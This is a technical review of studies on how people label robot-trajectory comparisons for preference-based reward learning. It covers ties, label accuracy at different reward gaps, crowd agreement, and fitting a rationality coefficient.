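Little is known about how people use the third answer. The researchers chose their noise setting from a pilot with three people, and it implies that someone with no preference says "about equal" roughly 85% of the time. The threshold model at δ = 1 puts this at 46%. The paper doesn't report how often participants chose "about equal", which would help decide between these two estimates, or how often they left the slider in the middle.

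Participants found the three-answer format easier than the slider, rating it 4.5 against 3.8 in the first experiment and 4.6 against 3.6 in the second. Wilde and colleagues reason that the "about equal" option makes comparisons even easier, and cite the 2019 paper for this, but participants in that study had only two answers to choose from. They had no forced-choice group in their own experiments either, so their ratings compare three answers with the slider's 21 and cannot show whether three are easier than two.

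### Three reasons to say "about equal"

The two routes in the earlier example differ only in how close they pass to the pan handle. A customer who says "about equal" may have noticed the difference and not mind it. They may have missed it because the clip was short or the camera angle was poor. Or they may be tired and pressing the middle button to finish.

An answer of "about equal" tells the robot how much a customer cares about a difference only if the customer saw it. The threshold model concludes either way that the gap in return is probably small. One "about equal" raised the robot's probability for "doesn't mind" from 50% to 68%, and three in a row would raise it to 90%. If the customer does mind but didn't see how close the arm came to the pan, the robot will be fairly sure that they don't mind and may plan a route that knocks it.

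Discarding ties, as Basu and colleagues' robot did with "I don't know" answers, would prevent this mistake, but it would also lose the information that sped up learning in three of the four simulated tasks. We can't tell from those simulations whether discarding ties would be better with real people, because every simulated tie came from a small perceived gap in return, rather than from a missed detail or a bored user.

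Estimating δ for each person solves part of the problem. Someone who says "about equal" to nearly everything will get a high δ, so the robot will infer little from each tie. But the model uses the same δ for all of a person's questions, so it cannot describe someone who notices small differences in speed but is poor at judging distances on a screen.

*Towards Uncertainty Unification* (2025) proposes a learning method that models people's uncertainty about their preferences and calibrates it across users, so that different people's expressed uncertainty can be compared. This calibration can account for some people being more hesitant than others, but two people can be equally hesitant for different reasons.

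Researchers could follow an "about equal" answer with the 2019 study's question about whether people could tell the two options apart. This would distinguish people who missed the difference from people who saw it but had no preference. Detecting low effort requires a different check, such as including a few pairs where one movement is plainly worse, because a person who calls those equal is probably not watching.

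## Human accuracy at known reward gaps

The Driver and Tosser study could not measure how often people made mistakes, because nobody knew its participants' true preferences. When people instead judge by a simulated task's programmed reward, researchers can choose pairs with a small, medium or large gap in return and measure how label accuracy changes. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) did this with simulated walking and running robots. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test and let people skip pairs.

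### The 2024 experiment

The labellers in *S-EPOA* watched pairs of 1.5-second segments and picked the one that better met a written goal. For a two-legged "cheetah", the goal was to run as fast as possible. For a four-legged robot, labellers looked first at whether it stood upright and then at its speed. They judged 60 pairs at each return difference, and they agreed with the programmed reward less often when the difference was smaller. With 60 pairs, an accuracy of 75% typically varies by about six points by chance, so the experiment could detect a large drop between neighbouring levels but not a small one.

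Mu and colleagues ran this test because they suspected that a popular method of choosing questions, called disagreement, leads to near-tied pairs. The robot trains several reward models on the same answers and asks about the pairs on which their predictions vary most. Mu and colleagues prove, using an approximation, that this variation grows as the true gap in return shrinks. If each model's estimate of a return is typically off by 1, the variance of the predictions is about 0.063 for two clips of equal return and 0.022 for a gap of 3.

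The proof assumes that the models' estimates scatter around the true returns. Early in training, the estimates may all be wrong in the same direction, so the result mainly applies once the robot has a fairly accurate estimate of the reward. Dennler and colleagues' geometric argument also predicts that close questions come late in training.

The 2024 remedy had the robot practise a range of distinct behaviours before asking any questions. It then favoured pairs from behaviours with different estimated returns, while still giving some weight to disagreement. In a running task, a simulated user could tell apart 46% of these pairs, compared with 24% of the pairs chosen by disagreement alone. For the running four-legged robot, the share rose only from 25% to 29%.

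### Three sizes of gap

Mu and colleagues used three tasks in the 2025 experiment. In two of them a simulated robot arm turns a dial or hammers a nail, and in the third a two-legged robot walks. The return differences were 300, 100 and 10 in the arm tasks and 30, 10 and 1 in the walking task. As the difference grew, labellers skipped fewer pairs and their answers agreed with the reward more often. The paper gives the values for each difference only in a chart, and its text describes only the direction of the trend.

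The raw reward differences are not comparable across tasks because the arm tasks award at most 10 points per step and the walking task at most 1. A 50-step segment can therefore collect up to 500 points in the arm tasks and 50 in walking, so a difference of 10 is the smallest gap in hammering but the middle one in walking. As shares of these maximums, the gaps are 60%, 20% and 2% in all three tasks. Even so, a 2% gap may be easier to see in a walking robot's posture than in the position of a gripper.

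The standard preference model uses a single β for all three levels in a task, so accuracy at one level predicts accuracy at the other two. If labellers were right 80% of the time at the middle level, the model predicts they would be right about 53% of the time at the smallest and 98% at the largest. Mu and colleagues did not fit β, so their result supports the general claim that close pairs are harder to compare, but it does not test the model's formula.

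The accuracy figures exclude skipped pairs. People look more accurate when they skip pairs they would have guessed on, so accuracy at the smallest difference is probably higher than it would be under forced choice. The *S-EPOA* description mentions no skip option, so its match rates may be closer to forced-choice accuracy.

### Who judged, and by what rule

In both experiments, the papers' authors did the labelling. They knew the tasks well and expected a particular result. Neither paper reports how many of them took part, whether they could tell which condition a pair came from, or how often they disagreed with each other. People new to the tasks might well make more mistakes.

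The sample size in *CLARIFY* is also unclear. The labellers judged 20 queries at each difference "across 3 random seeds", which could mean 20 or 60 pairs per difference. With 20 pairs and no skips, an accuracy of 75% would typically vary by about ten percentage points by chance.

Some of the labels counted as errors may not have been errors of judgement. The walking instructions told labellers to choose the robot that stood more stably, to compare movement only if stability was the same, and to compare upright posture only if both were the same. The programmed reward combines these components into one number, so a large advantage in one can outweigh a small disadvantage in another. For example, a labeller who follows the instructions picks a robot that stands slightly more stably but hardly moves over one that wobbles a little but walks well, even if the second has the higher return.

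Such conflicts are probably more common when the returns are close, because a close total often means each clip is better in some respect. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from the instructions rather than from people failing to see a difference. Researchers could separate the two by showing each labeller the same pair several times. A labeller who follows the instructions would keep giving the same "wrong" answer, while one who can't see the difference would switch.

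### Choosing pairs by learned distance

CLARIFY is designed to avoid pairs that people will skip. Choosing questions by information gain serves a similar purpose, but it calculates question difficulty from an assumed preference model, whereas CLARIFY learns it from earlier answers and skips. CLARIFY chooses from a fixed collection of recorded robot movements and cannot generate new ones.

The robot first asks about a batch of random pairs. A neural network called an encoder then turns each segment into a list of 16 numbers, which gives it a position in an abstract space. Training moves these positions in two ways:

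- If a labeller preferred one segment, the encoder pushes the pair apart. If the labeller skipped, it pulls the pair together.
- The encoder also takes two answered queries at a time, with winners W and W′ and losers L and L′. It tries to make d(W, L′) + d(W′, L) larger than d(W, W′) + d(L, L′), where d is the distance between two segments. Winners then gather in one region and losers in another.

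Comparing two queries gets more out of a small dataset, since 1,000 answers make almost 500,000 pairs. It also takes into account which segment won, which the simple push and pull ignores. In a simulated task where an arm sweeps an object into a target area, a robot trained without either rule succeeded in 40% of attempts. Push and pull alone raised this to 53%, comparing two queries alone to 62%, and both together to 68%.

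After training, the robot checks how often labellers answered queries at each distance. It gives each distance two scores, the share answered minus the share skipped (with negative results set to zero) and the share answered divided by the share skipped. It rescales each set of scores to add up to 1 and averages them. With made-up shares for three distances, the calculation looks like this:

| Distance between segments | Answered | Difference score | Ratio score | Final weight |
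|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.87 |
| Medium | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Short | 30% | 0 | 0.43 | 0.04 |

The robot draws candidate pairs at random and keeps or rejects each one according to these weights. It is about nine times as likely to keep a long-distance pair as a medium-distance one. From the pairs it keeps, the robot asks about those with the most disagreement, retrains the encoder on the new answers, and repeats the process.

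Simply picking the pairs most likely to get an answer worked less well. The success rate fell from 68% to 49% in sweeping and from 78% to 61% in dial turning. Mu and colleagues suspect that the chosen queries were too similar to one another.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* reports that a margin-based training rule, a type it attributes to CLARIFY, was unstable in several tasks and did worse than the paper's alternative. The rule compares a segment with one similar and one dissimilar segment, and stops adjusting them once the dissimilar one is farther from the first than the similar one is by a set margin. The rules printed in *CLARIFY* have no such cut-off, so this was not a direct test of its method.

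### What skipping costs in simulation

To test learning on a larger scale, Mu and colleagues used a simulated user that skips a pair when the gap in return is below a threshold, set at 0.5 or 0.7 times the return of an average segment. B-Pref, a widely used set of simulated users, instead skips segments whose returns are too small.

The paper calls this multiplier the "skip rate", but the share of queries actually skipped also depends on which pairs the robot chooses. With the multiplier at 0.5, the simulated user skipped between 24% and 87% of queries. The next table compares CLARIFY with MR, a plain reward model, and OPRL, which chooses queries by disagreement. Each cell gives the share of queries answered, followed by the robot's final performance. Performance is the success rate, except for walking, where it is the return over a whole episode.

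| Task | Plain reward model | Disagreement | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial turning | 47% answered; 14% success | 32% answered; 57% success | 76% answered; 78% success |
| Hammering | 50%; 0.1% | 13%; 15% | 63%; 27% |
| Sweeping | 37%; 23% | 26%; 61% | 69%; 68% |
| Walking | 36%; return 323 | 16%; return 646 | 47%; return 796 |

Disagreement had the most skipped queries in all four tasks, as the 2024 proof would suggest. In hammering, only about 127 of its 1,000 queries would have produced a usable label, compared with 627 for CLARIFY. Yet Disagreement learned much better than the plain reward model, which received more answers. The reward models had the same structure, so the difference is probably that Disagreement asked about more informative pairs.

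A test with different numbers of queries supports the same conclusion. In dial turning, CLARIFY reached 77% success with 500 queries, while the baseline reached 59% with 2,000. The paper labels this baseline MR, but its averages at 1,000 queries are identical to those reported elsewhere for disagreement. If the baseline was disagreement, and if the shares in the table above hold for other numbers of queries, it had about 630 usable labels to CLARIFY's 380 and still did worse.

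Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 makes the simulated user skip pairs with larger gaps. The effect on learning was uneven:

| Task | Trained on true reward | CLARIFY, 0.5 → 0.7 | Disagreement, 0.5 → 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box | 95% | 29% → 18% | 8% → 7% |
| Dial turning | 77% | 78% → 79% | 57% → 63% |
| Opening a drawer | 99% | 84% → 79% | 73% → 47% |
| Pulling a handle | 99% | 95% → 95% | 84% → 84% |
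| Hammering | 72% | 27% → 29% | 15% → 5% |
| Inserting a peg | 88% | 24% → 23% | 22% → 24% |
| Sweeping | 79% | 68% → 60% | 61% → 52% |
| Running (return) | 607 | 617 → 593 | 532 → 514 |
| Walking (return) | 830 | 796 → 817 | 646 → 664 |

Disagreement lost 26 points in drawer opening and 10 in hammering but improved slightly in dial turning and walking. Many of the changes are small compared with the variation between the six runs used for each figure. The table has no results for a user who never skips, so it can't show how much skipping lowers performance overall.

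A detail in the appendix suggests that skipping comparisons can greatly reduce performance. For closing a box, pulling a handle and sweeping, Mu and colleagues used higher-quality recorded data than an earlier study had, to avoid having every method fail when a user skips comparisons.

The CLARIFY researchers also changed how one competitor, LiRE, handled close pairs. LiRE normally treats them as ties and learns from them, but in this comparison they excluded those pairs from its reward learning. Bıyık and colleagues' simulations showed that discarding ties can slow learning, so LiRE might have done better with its usual rule. CLARIFY's reward model also ignored skipped pairs, but its encoder still used them to choose later questions.

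### The walking task with human labels

Mu and colleagues then used human labels to compare CLARIFY with disagreement in the walking task. They ran each method three times with 100 labels per run, and the robot chose its questions in batches of 20.

| Measure | CLARIFY | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Query clarity ratio | 63% ± 9 | 53% ± 6 |
| Label accuracy, answered queries only | 87% ± 9 | 67% ± 5 |
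| Return of the trained robot | 421 ± 52 | 266 ± 34 |

Per 100 queries, these averages give about 55 correct labels, 8 wrong ones and 37 skips for CLARIFY, and about 36 correct labels, 18 wrong ones and 47 skips for Disagreement (which add up to 101 because of rounding). CLARIFY's labellers skipped less often, so selective skipping is unlikely to explain their higher accuracy. They seem to have had easier pairs to compare.

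Three runs per method leave a lot of uncertainty. If the ± figures are standard deviations across runs, a two-sample t-test gives p-values of roughly 0.25 for clarity, 0.05 for accuracy and 0.02 for return. The evidence that CLARIFY produced a better walking robot is therefore stronger than the evidence that people skipped fewer of its questions.

The clarity result may also rest on fewer than 100 pairs per run, even though each run had 100 labels. If each run's ratio was a whole percentage, only one set of values fits the printed averages and spreads: 55, 60 and 75% for CLARIFY, and 45, 55 and 60% for disagreement. All six are multiples of five, which would be unlikely with 100 pairs per run but certain with 20. If each run had 20 pairs, labellers answered 38 of 60 pairs under CLARIFY and 32 of 60 under disagreement, a difference of six pairs.

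The simulated user skips close pairs and answers the rest correctly. It answered only 16% of the walking pairs chosen by disagreement, while the human labellers answered 53% and got a third of those wrong. The humans and the simulated user did not judge the same pairs, but the contrast suggests that people often answer where the simulated user would skip.

The robots trained on human labels also performed much worse than those trained on simulated labels. Their return was 421 compared with 796 with CLARIFY, and 266 compared with 646 with disagreement. Part of this gap comes from the number of queries, since the simulated runs used 200 and the human runs used 100. The wrong answers probably account for some of the rest, but Mu and colleagues did not separate the two causes by running the simulated user with 100 queries.

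## Fifty people judging each pair of walker videos

Mu and colleagues labelled the videos for their own experiments, so their results don't show how often strangers would disagree about the same pair. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), fifty people judged every pair. That is enough answers to see how opinion splits, and one person's mistake hardly affects the majority.

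### The crowd and its instructions

Metcalf and colleagues at Apple used a simulated two-legged robot called the walker for three tasks: standing, walking and running. For each task they trained one robot on the crowd's answers, one on answers from a simulated user, and one directly on the task's programmed reward. The simulated user picked whichever segment had the higher return.

The crowd answered in ten rounds, 20,000 simulation steps apart. In each round the robot chose 200 pairs by disagreement, the crowd judged them, and the learner used 100 of them. The researchers repeated the training with ten random draws of 100 pairs, because the choice of pairs affects what the robot learns.

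Participants watched two clips side by side and chose one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, both are equally preferred, or "cannot tell". The majority answer became the label. If "cannot tell" won, the researchers dropped the pair.

The instructions for walking came from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early study of learning from comparisons. They define the robot's centre as the joint where its three limbs meet. The first priority is moving the centre to the right, and its height breaks rough ties. Metcalf and colleagues wrote similar instructions for standing and running. Mu and colleagues had put stability before movement in a two-legged walking task. People in the two studies could therefore label the same clips in opposite ways while following their instructions.

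The judges were 2,033 people in 46 countries, recruited through an internal platform. They gave about 280,000 answers in total, an average of 138 each, but the number varied widely, and one person gave 1,897. Nobody judged the same pair twice, so the study can't show how often people contradict themselves. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about robot actions, measures this by repeating questions to the same person.

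The platform required participants to read English, but Metcalf and colleagues don't mention testing whether participants understood the task. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used stricter checks to collect 8,749 comparisons of robot videos on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers first had to judge at least eight of ten clear-cut pairs correctly. Someone guessing among the three possible answers would pass about once in 300 attempts. Workers also had to explain their choices in writing, which the researchers found made the answers more accurate. The paper doesn't report how often workers agreed with one another, so we can't tell from it how much such checks would have reduced disagreement among Metcalf and colleagues' participants.

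### The same videos with three different questions

Before the first round, the robot moved at random for 1,000 steps and then explored for 9,000 steps without a goal. It had no information about any task yet, so the researchers could use the same 200 pairs of videos for all three tasks. Differences between the tasks in this round therefore come from the question people answered, not the videos.

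"Cannot tell" was the most common answer on 27 of the 200 pairs. On the other 173, the majority label matched the simulated user's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Each figure would typically vary by three or four percentage points by chance. Standing and walking are therefore too close to separate, but agreement was probably lower for running. One possible reason is that when two robots are thrashing on the floor, one may still be more upright than the other, but it is hard to say which is running better.

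Ties lower these figures because the simulated user never called a pair equal, so every pair the crowd called equal counts as a mismatch. The paper shows the share of ties only in a chart, but if ties made up a tenth of the crowd's labels for running, about 64% of the other labels would have matched.

The match rates also can't be compared directly with a single labeller's accuracy, because voting removes much of the random error. If 60% of people prefer one clip, a randomly chosen person picks it 60% of the time, but a majority vote of fifty people picks it about 90% of the time. The remaining mismatches must come mostly from pairs on which opinion was almost evenly divided, or pairs where most people preferred the clip with the lower reward.

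Most of the crowd's preferences were weak in the first round. Metcalf and colleagues scored each pair from 0, for evenly split votes, to 1, for a unanimous choice, and most pairs scored below 0.4. (The scaling constant printed in their formula has to be inverted for the score to reach 1.) In a two-way vote, a score of 0.4 corresponds to a split of 40 to 10, so a "weak" preference could be anything from an even split to a view shared by almost four people in five.

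### Agreement over the ten rounds

To measure agreement across a whole round, Metcalf and colleagues used Fleiss' κ, which compares how often two randomly chosen raters give the same answer with how often they would do so by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Across the three tasks, κ rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, or from poor to moderate agreement by the paper's labels.

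In a simplified case, these κ values can be converted into vote splits. Suppose people use only two answers, both equally common overall, and the same share p of them picks the more popular clip in every pair. Then κ = (2p − 1)². A κ of 0.1 corresponds to a vote of about two to one, and a κ of 0.45 to a vote of 42 to 8.

With four possible answers, κ can also be low when people see the same thing. If all fifty participants find the left clip very slightly better, half might pick it and half might answer "equally preferred". Fleiss' κ treats the answers as unordered categories, so this split counts as much disagreement as one where half pick the left clip and half the right. It would occur if people differ in how large a difference they need to see before they state a preference, which may explain some of the early disagreement.

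The rise was uneven across tasks. By the eighth round, people agreed strongly on most standing pairs, but for walking and running, low agreement was about as common as high agreement. In the last round of those two tasks, ties were still about as common as preferences.

### What the robots learned

The next table shows how well the robots performed by the programmed reward. Each score is a robot's return divided by that of the robot trained directly on this reward, at the same stage of training. Each cell lists the score from crowd labels first, then the score from simulated labels.

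| Stage of training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one round of labels | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
| Average up to the last round | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| Average after the last round | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

After one round, the robot was compared with one that had also had very little training, so the 1.01 for running doesn't mean that it ran well.

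Crowd labels gave better results than simulated labels after the first round, even for running, where the two matched on only 58% of pairs. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the crowd's ties. When two robots are both flailing, the simulated user still picks a winner, while a tie lets the learner treat neither movement as much better. Another possibility is that people give credit for early signs of progress. In the 2017 study, a simulated four-legged robot learned better from people's answers than from simulated ones, apparently because people were instructed to prefer robots that stood upright. The programmed reward also had a bonus for standing upright, but it was less useful for learning. Neither study tested its explanation separately.

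From then until the last round, the two kinds of labels gave almost the same average results. After the last round, at 190,000 steps, the robots trained on crowd labels fell behind, especially in standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that once the robot's movements were close to the target, people could no longer guide it as well as the simulated user could.

The timing doesn't establish that the late answers caused the problem. After the last round, the robot trained for another 310,000 steps on a fixed reward function. That function was learned from answers in all ten rounds, and training on it for that long could expose a flaw from any of them. Researchers could isolate the effect of the late answers by training one robot on early crowd labels and late simulated labels, and another on early simulated labels and late crowd labels.

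Scoring the robots by the programmed reward also favors the simulated user, whose answers come directly from that reward. The robot that learned to walk from crowd labels was actually running, with both feet off the ground at once. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) describes the walking reward as including a term for reaching a minimum forward speed. A participant who prioritized movement to the right had reason to prefer a robot that went much faster than that minimum. The 0.80 for walking may therefore be partly due to the robot doing what people asked for.

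### Training on the pairs people agreed about

If disagreement is a sign of bad labels, training only on the pairs with the most agreement should help. Metcalf and colleagues tested this with the first round's answers by training robots on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, 100 random pairs, or the 100 pairs with the lowest agreement.

| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
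|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results in all three tasks, so agreement is some indication of a label's quality. But random pairs gave better results than the pairs with the highest agreement in standing and walking, and the difference between the two in running was within one standard deviation.

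Only about 30 pairs in each task reached moderate agreement, so most pairs in the "highest" set were still contentious. Because only 173 pairs were usable, the highest and lowest sets shared 27 of them, which probably makes the two sets look more alike than they would with more data.

That doesn't explain why random pairs did better. The pairs that people agree on may be too similar, for example if every pair shows one robot plainly upright and the other plainly on the floor. A learner trained on these would learn little about the movements in between. Mu and colleagues suspected something similar when their robot learned less from the pairs people were most likely to answer. Filtering may also remove the weak preferences and ties that Metcalf and colleagues think made the crowd's first-round labels useful. They ran the comparison only on the first round, when the robot's movements were mostly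 unstructured, so filtering might work differently on later pairs.

A learner could give some people's votes more weight instead of discarding pairs. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, estimate how reliable each person is from how their answers vary together with everyone else's. They tested this on simulated crowds of 7 to 15 users. In most cases, robots trained on the weighted votes did better than those trained on majority votes, especially when some users made many more errors than others.

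The method assumes that people make independent errors and that most of them judge by the right reward function. If most of a crowd prefers fast walking but the programmed reward does not, the weighted vote would give the most influence to the people who favour speed most consistently, and it would match the programmed reward no better than before. Chhan and colleagues suggest that the same calculation can reveal a minority that judges by a different rule, but researchers can't use it to determine which group follows the rule they intended.

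### Whether late pairs are harder to judge

The paper lists as a main finding that labelling gets harder for people as the robot approaches the target behaviour. But it later says that rising agreement and fewer ties suggest the task gets easier, possibly because one of the two movements is more often a better example.

Late pairs may be harder to judge, since the robots performed worse after the last round and, for walking, the crowd's labels matched the reward less often in the last two rounds. For standing and running, however, the match rate rose slightly towards the end. People also found at least as many pairs impossible to judge in the first round as in any later one, and "cannot tell" never won on more than 27 pairs in a round.

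Both statements could be true if people shared a rule that differed from the programmed reward. As the robot's movements became clearer, people could apply their rule more consistently and would agree more often. A robot trained on their answers would still score poorly on the programmed reward.

Standing fits this account best. It had the most agreement between people late in training, the lowest match with the reward over all of training, and by far the largest gap in final performance. If people had been judging by return, a strong majority of fifty would almost always have picked the segment with the higher return.

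Nobody asked participants what they looked for, but they could have judged standing by something other than the reward, which combines terms for an upright torso and a minimum torso height. Two robots that both stand tall enough might receive almost the same return, and the simulated user would still prefer the one with the slightly higher return. People might agree that the robot that sways less is standing better.

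In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared simulated robot movements, with each segment's return displayed above the clip as a guide for ambiguous pairs. In some comparisons, such as the one the paper illustrates, most of them still preferred the segment with the lower return. The paper's explanation is that a movement can score well but look clumsy or indirect. It doesn't report how often volunteers preferred the lower-return segment.

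Agreement can also rise because some pairs become very easy, even if people are still guessing on the others. Suppose that in the last round people agree unanimously on 45% of pairs, because one robot falls over, and are evenly split on the rest. Then κ is 0.45, the same as the measured value, even though people are guessing on more than half of the pairs. If the unanimous answers match the reward and the answers on the other pairs match it half the time, the overall match rate is about 73%. The learner has probably already learned that falling over is bad, so it gains little from the easy pairs and needs answers on the ones people can't decide.

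This could explain the results for walking and running, where pairs with high and low agreement were about equally common late in training. It explains standing less well, because people agreed strongly on most pairs and the robot still ended far behind.

The paper doesn't report how large the return gaps were in each round, which would help decide between the two accounts. Under the standard preference model with a fixed β, the typical gap would have to grow about two and a half times to raise κ from 0.1 to 0.45. If the gaps grew that much, people may have had easier pairs to judge. If the gaps stayed the same or shrank, people were responding to something other than return. The researchers could check this with their existing votes by grouping the pairs in each round by return gap and comparing how the fifty votes split.

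### Agreement about robots that succeed or fail

People have a clearer standard for judging robot arms that handle objects, because they can often see whether the arm completed its task. In *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), three annotators compared videos of such robots in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, and in a simulation matched to a real two-armed robot that stacked blocks and picked up cups.

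The annotators judged 200 pairs in each setting. Both robots succeeded in 66 pairs, both failed in 67, and one succeeded while the other failed in the remaining 67. The annotators had to pick the better video based on smoothness, continuity, task completion and control of force, and could not answer "about equal".

All three people made the same choice on 78.5% of the LIBERO pairs and 80.0% of the others. Three people guessing at random would all agree 25% of the time. If both answers were equally common, these rates correspond to a Fleiss' κ of about 0.71 and 0.73, well above the 0.45 in the last round of the walker study.

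Wang and colleagues don't report agreement separately for the three types of pair, but a minimum can be calculated from the totals. Even if the annotators were unanimous on all 67 pairs in which only one robot succeeded, they must have been unanimous on at least 68% of the other LIBERO pairs and 70% of the other pairs in the second setting. That corresponds to a κ of nearly 0.6. So the annotators usually agreed even when both robots succeeded or both failed.

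*RoboArena* (2025), a project that tests robots in several laboratories, gives some idea of how people choose in such cases. Evaluators rated how far each of two robots got with a task and also said which they preferred. In 11% of comparisons, the preference did not follow from the ratings. For instance, one evaluator saw both robots complete the whole task and preferred the one that succeeded on the first try.

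Two studies show how much experts' agreement depends on the videos they rate. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), eight experts in robotics and related fields saw a reference video of a robot and two computer-generated versions of it, and chose the better version. Their agreement (κ) was only about 0.4. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts scored robot videos from 1 to 10 for completion, smoothness, collisions and efficiency, and their scores agreed closely.

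| Study | Raters per item | Possible answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues, first round | 50 crowd workers | Four | κ about 0.1 |
| Metcalf and colleagues, last round | 50 crowd workers | Four | κ 0.45 |
| *Persistent Robot World Models* | 8 experts | Two | κ about 0.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 annotators | Two | Unanimous on 78.5% and 80.0% (κ about 0.71 and 0.73) |
| *Eval-Actions* | 10 experts | Score from 1 to 10 | Single-rater reliability 0.88 |

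The reliability in the last row would be 1 if all experts gave identical scores. It is on a different scale from κ. It tends to be high when the videos vary widely in quality, because experts can disagree by a point and still rank a smooth success far above a collision. The walker pairs were chosen by disagreement, which tends to favour close comparisons. The same ten experts might agree much less if they had to choose between two videos that had both scored 7.

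## Fitting a rationality coefficient to seven users

Agreement and label accuracy both depend on how close the compared trajectories are, so neither describes the raters alone. Fitting a rationality coefficient, β, should separate people's reliability from the difficulty of the pairs, because the preference model already predicts more mistakes when the return gap is small. Most reward-learning methods use a fixed β, often 1, instead of measuring it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested whether measuring β makes a difference, using simulated users and seven real people.

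### How calibration works

Researchers give a person a reward function, such as 2 points for each step on a red tile and −1 for each step on a blue one, and the person uses it to compare pairs of trajectories. The researchers can calculate the return of each trajectory, so β is the only unknown in the preference model. They choose the β that makes the person's answers most probable, a method called maximum-likelihood fitting.

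Suppose a person makes 20 comparisons, all with a return gap of 1, and gets 15 right. For any given β, the probability of these answers is

p¹⁵ × (1 − p)⁵, where p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β)).

The likelihood is highest when p is 0.75, the share the person got right, which gives β = ln 3, or about 1.10. With only twenty answers, a 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.15 to 2.2. If all the gaps had been 10 instead of 1, the same answers would give a β of 0.11.

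When the gaps vary, β depends on which answers were wrong as well as how many. Suppose someone answers ten questions, five with a gap of 0.5 and five with a gap of 5, and makes one mistake. The fitted β is about 2.8 if the mistake was on a close pair and about 0.34 if it was on a wide pair. Label accuracy is 90% in both cases, but a single accidental wrong answer on an obvious pair can reduce the estimate to about an eighth of what it would be if the mistake were on a close pair.

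If the person gets all 20 comparisons right, β has no finite estimate, because raising it always makes a perfect record more likely. The answers still rule out low values. With a gap of 1, someone whose β is 1.8 would get all 20 right less than 5% of the time. To find an upper limit, researchers would need to ask about closer pairs until the person makes some mistakes.

*Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a similar problem with a related choice model, in a pilot study where participants did not compare trajectories. Two participants chose the same option in every trial, so the researchers could not get a stable fit for them.

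### Seven people on a coloured grid

Ghosal and colleagues' participants were 21 to 58 years old and worked with a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours. Each reward function assigned a point value to each colour. A path could have up to 25 steps, and reaching the goal in the bottom-right corner earned another 250 points.

Each person worked with five reward functions. For each, they gave five demonstrations, steering a marker across the grid with the arrow keys, and made five comparisons between computer-generated paths. The researchers then held out one reward function at a time. They fitted one β for demonstrations and another for comparisons using the person's feedback on the other four, and had the learner infer the fifth from the person's feedback on it. They repeated the inference with β set to 1. Seven people and five reward functions gave 35 tests.

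The score was how much worse the learner would do by planning with the inferred reward function than with the true one. The researchers compared the two settings with paired t-tests:

| Feedback the learner used | Effect of fitting β | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No detectable difference | 0.34 |
| The learner chose between the two | Better | 0.0001 |

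The gain was clearest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to use. A learner that assumes β = 1 for every kind treats a clumsy demonstration and a careful comparison as equally reliable. With β fitted separately for each kind, the learner can detect that a person's comparisons are more reliable and request more of them.

These p-values may be too small. The paper's error bars treat the 35 tests as separate results, and if the t-tests did too, they counted each person's five results as independent. Any two of a person's five fits also share most of their calibration data. For comparisons, seven people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

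The paper doesn't report the fitted values. Each fit for comparisons used 20 answers from someone who rarely made mistakes, so some participants may well have made none, in which case their fits would have no finite β. The paper doesn't specify a maximum β for such cases.

### Why the comparisons were easy

Participants compared paths almost perfectly, and the interface helped them. It drew each path on a map, showed how many steps it took on each colour, and set no time limit. People could find the better path by arithmetic. For example, if red was worth 2 points and blue −1, a path with 10 red steps and 6 blue ones earned 14 points, and one with 7 red and 12 blue earned 2. If only one path reached the goal, the 250-point bonus probably made it the better one, though the paper doesn't report how often that happened.

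Demonstrations were harder than comparisons by design. The marker moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the person didn't press a key. Everyone also gave all 25 demonstrations first, so they had practised with each reward function before starting the comparisons.

Someone watching a video of a real robot has no such counts. To judge the drinks robot by a rule about time and distance from the pan, the viewer has to estimate both by eye, possibly from a poor camera angle, and weigh them against each other. Mistakes would be more common and β lower, so a default of 1 could easily be too high. The lack of a detectable benefit on the grid is therefore weak evidence that robots can safely use a default β for video comparisons.

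In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked participants to compare paths of a delivery van on a grid after learning what each kind of tile was worth. Without displayed scores, 48.6% of answers favoured the path with the higher return. In a separate group that saw each path's score, 75.3% did. Better arithmetic explains only part of this difference, because the display also encouraged people to judge by the score.

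Calibration would be harder with video, because researchers would have to get viewers to adopt a rule such as "one second is worth two centimetres of clearance". Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes researchers can get people to adopt a given reward function.

### Why a β that is too high does more harm

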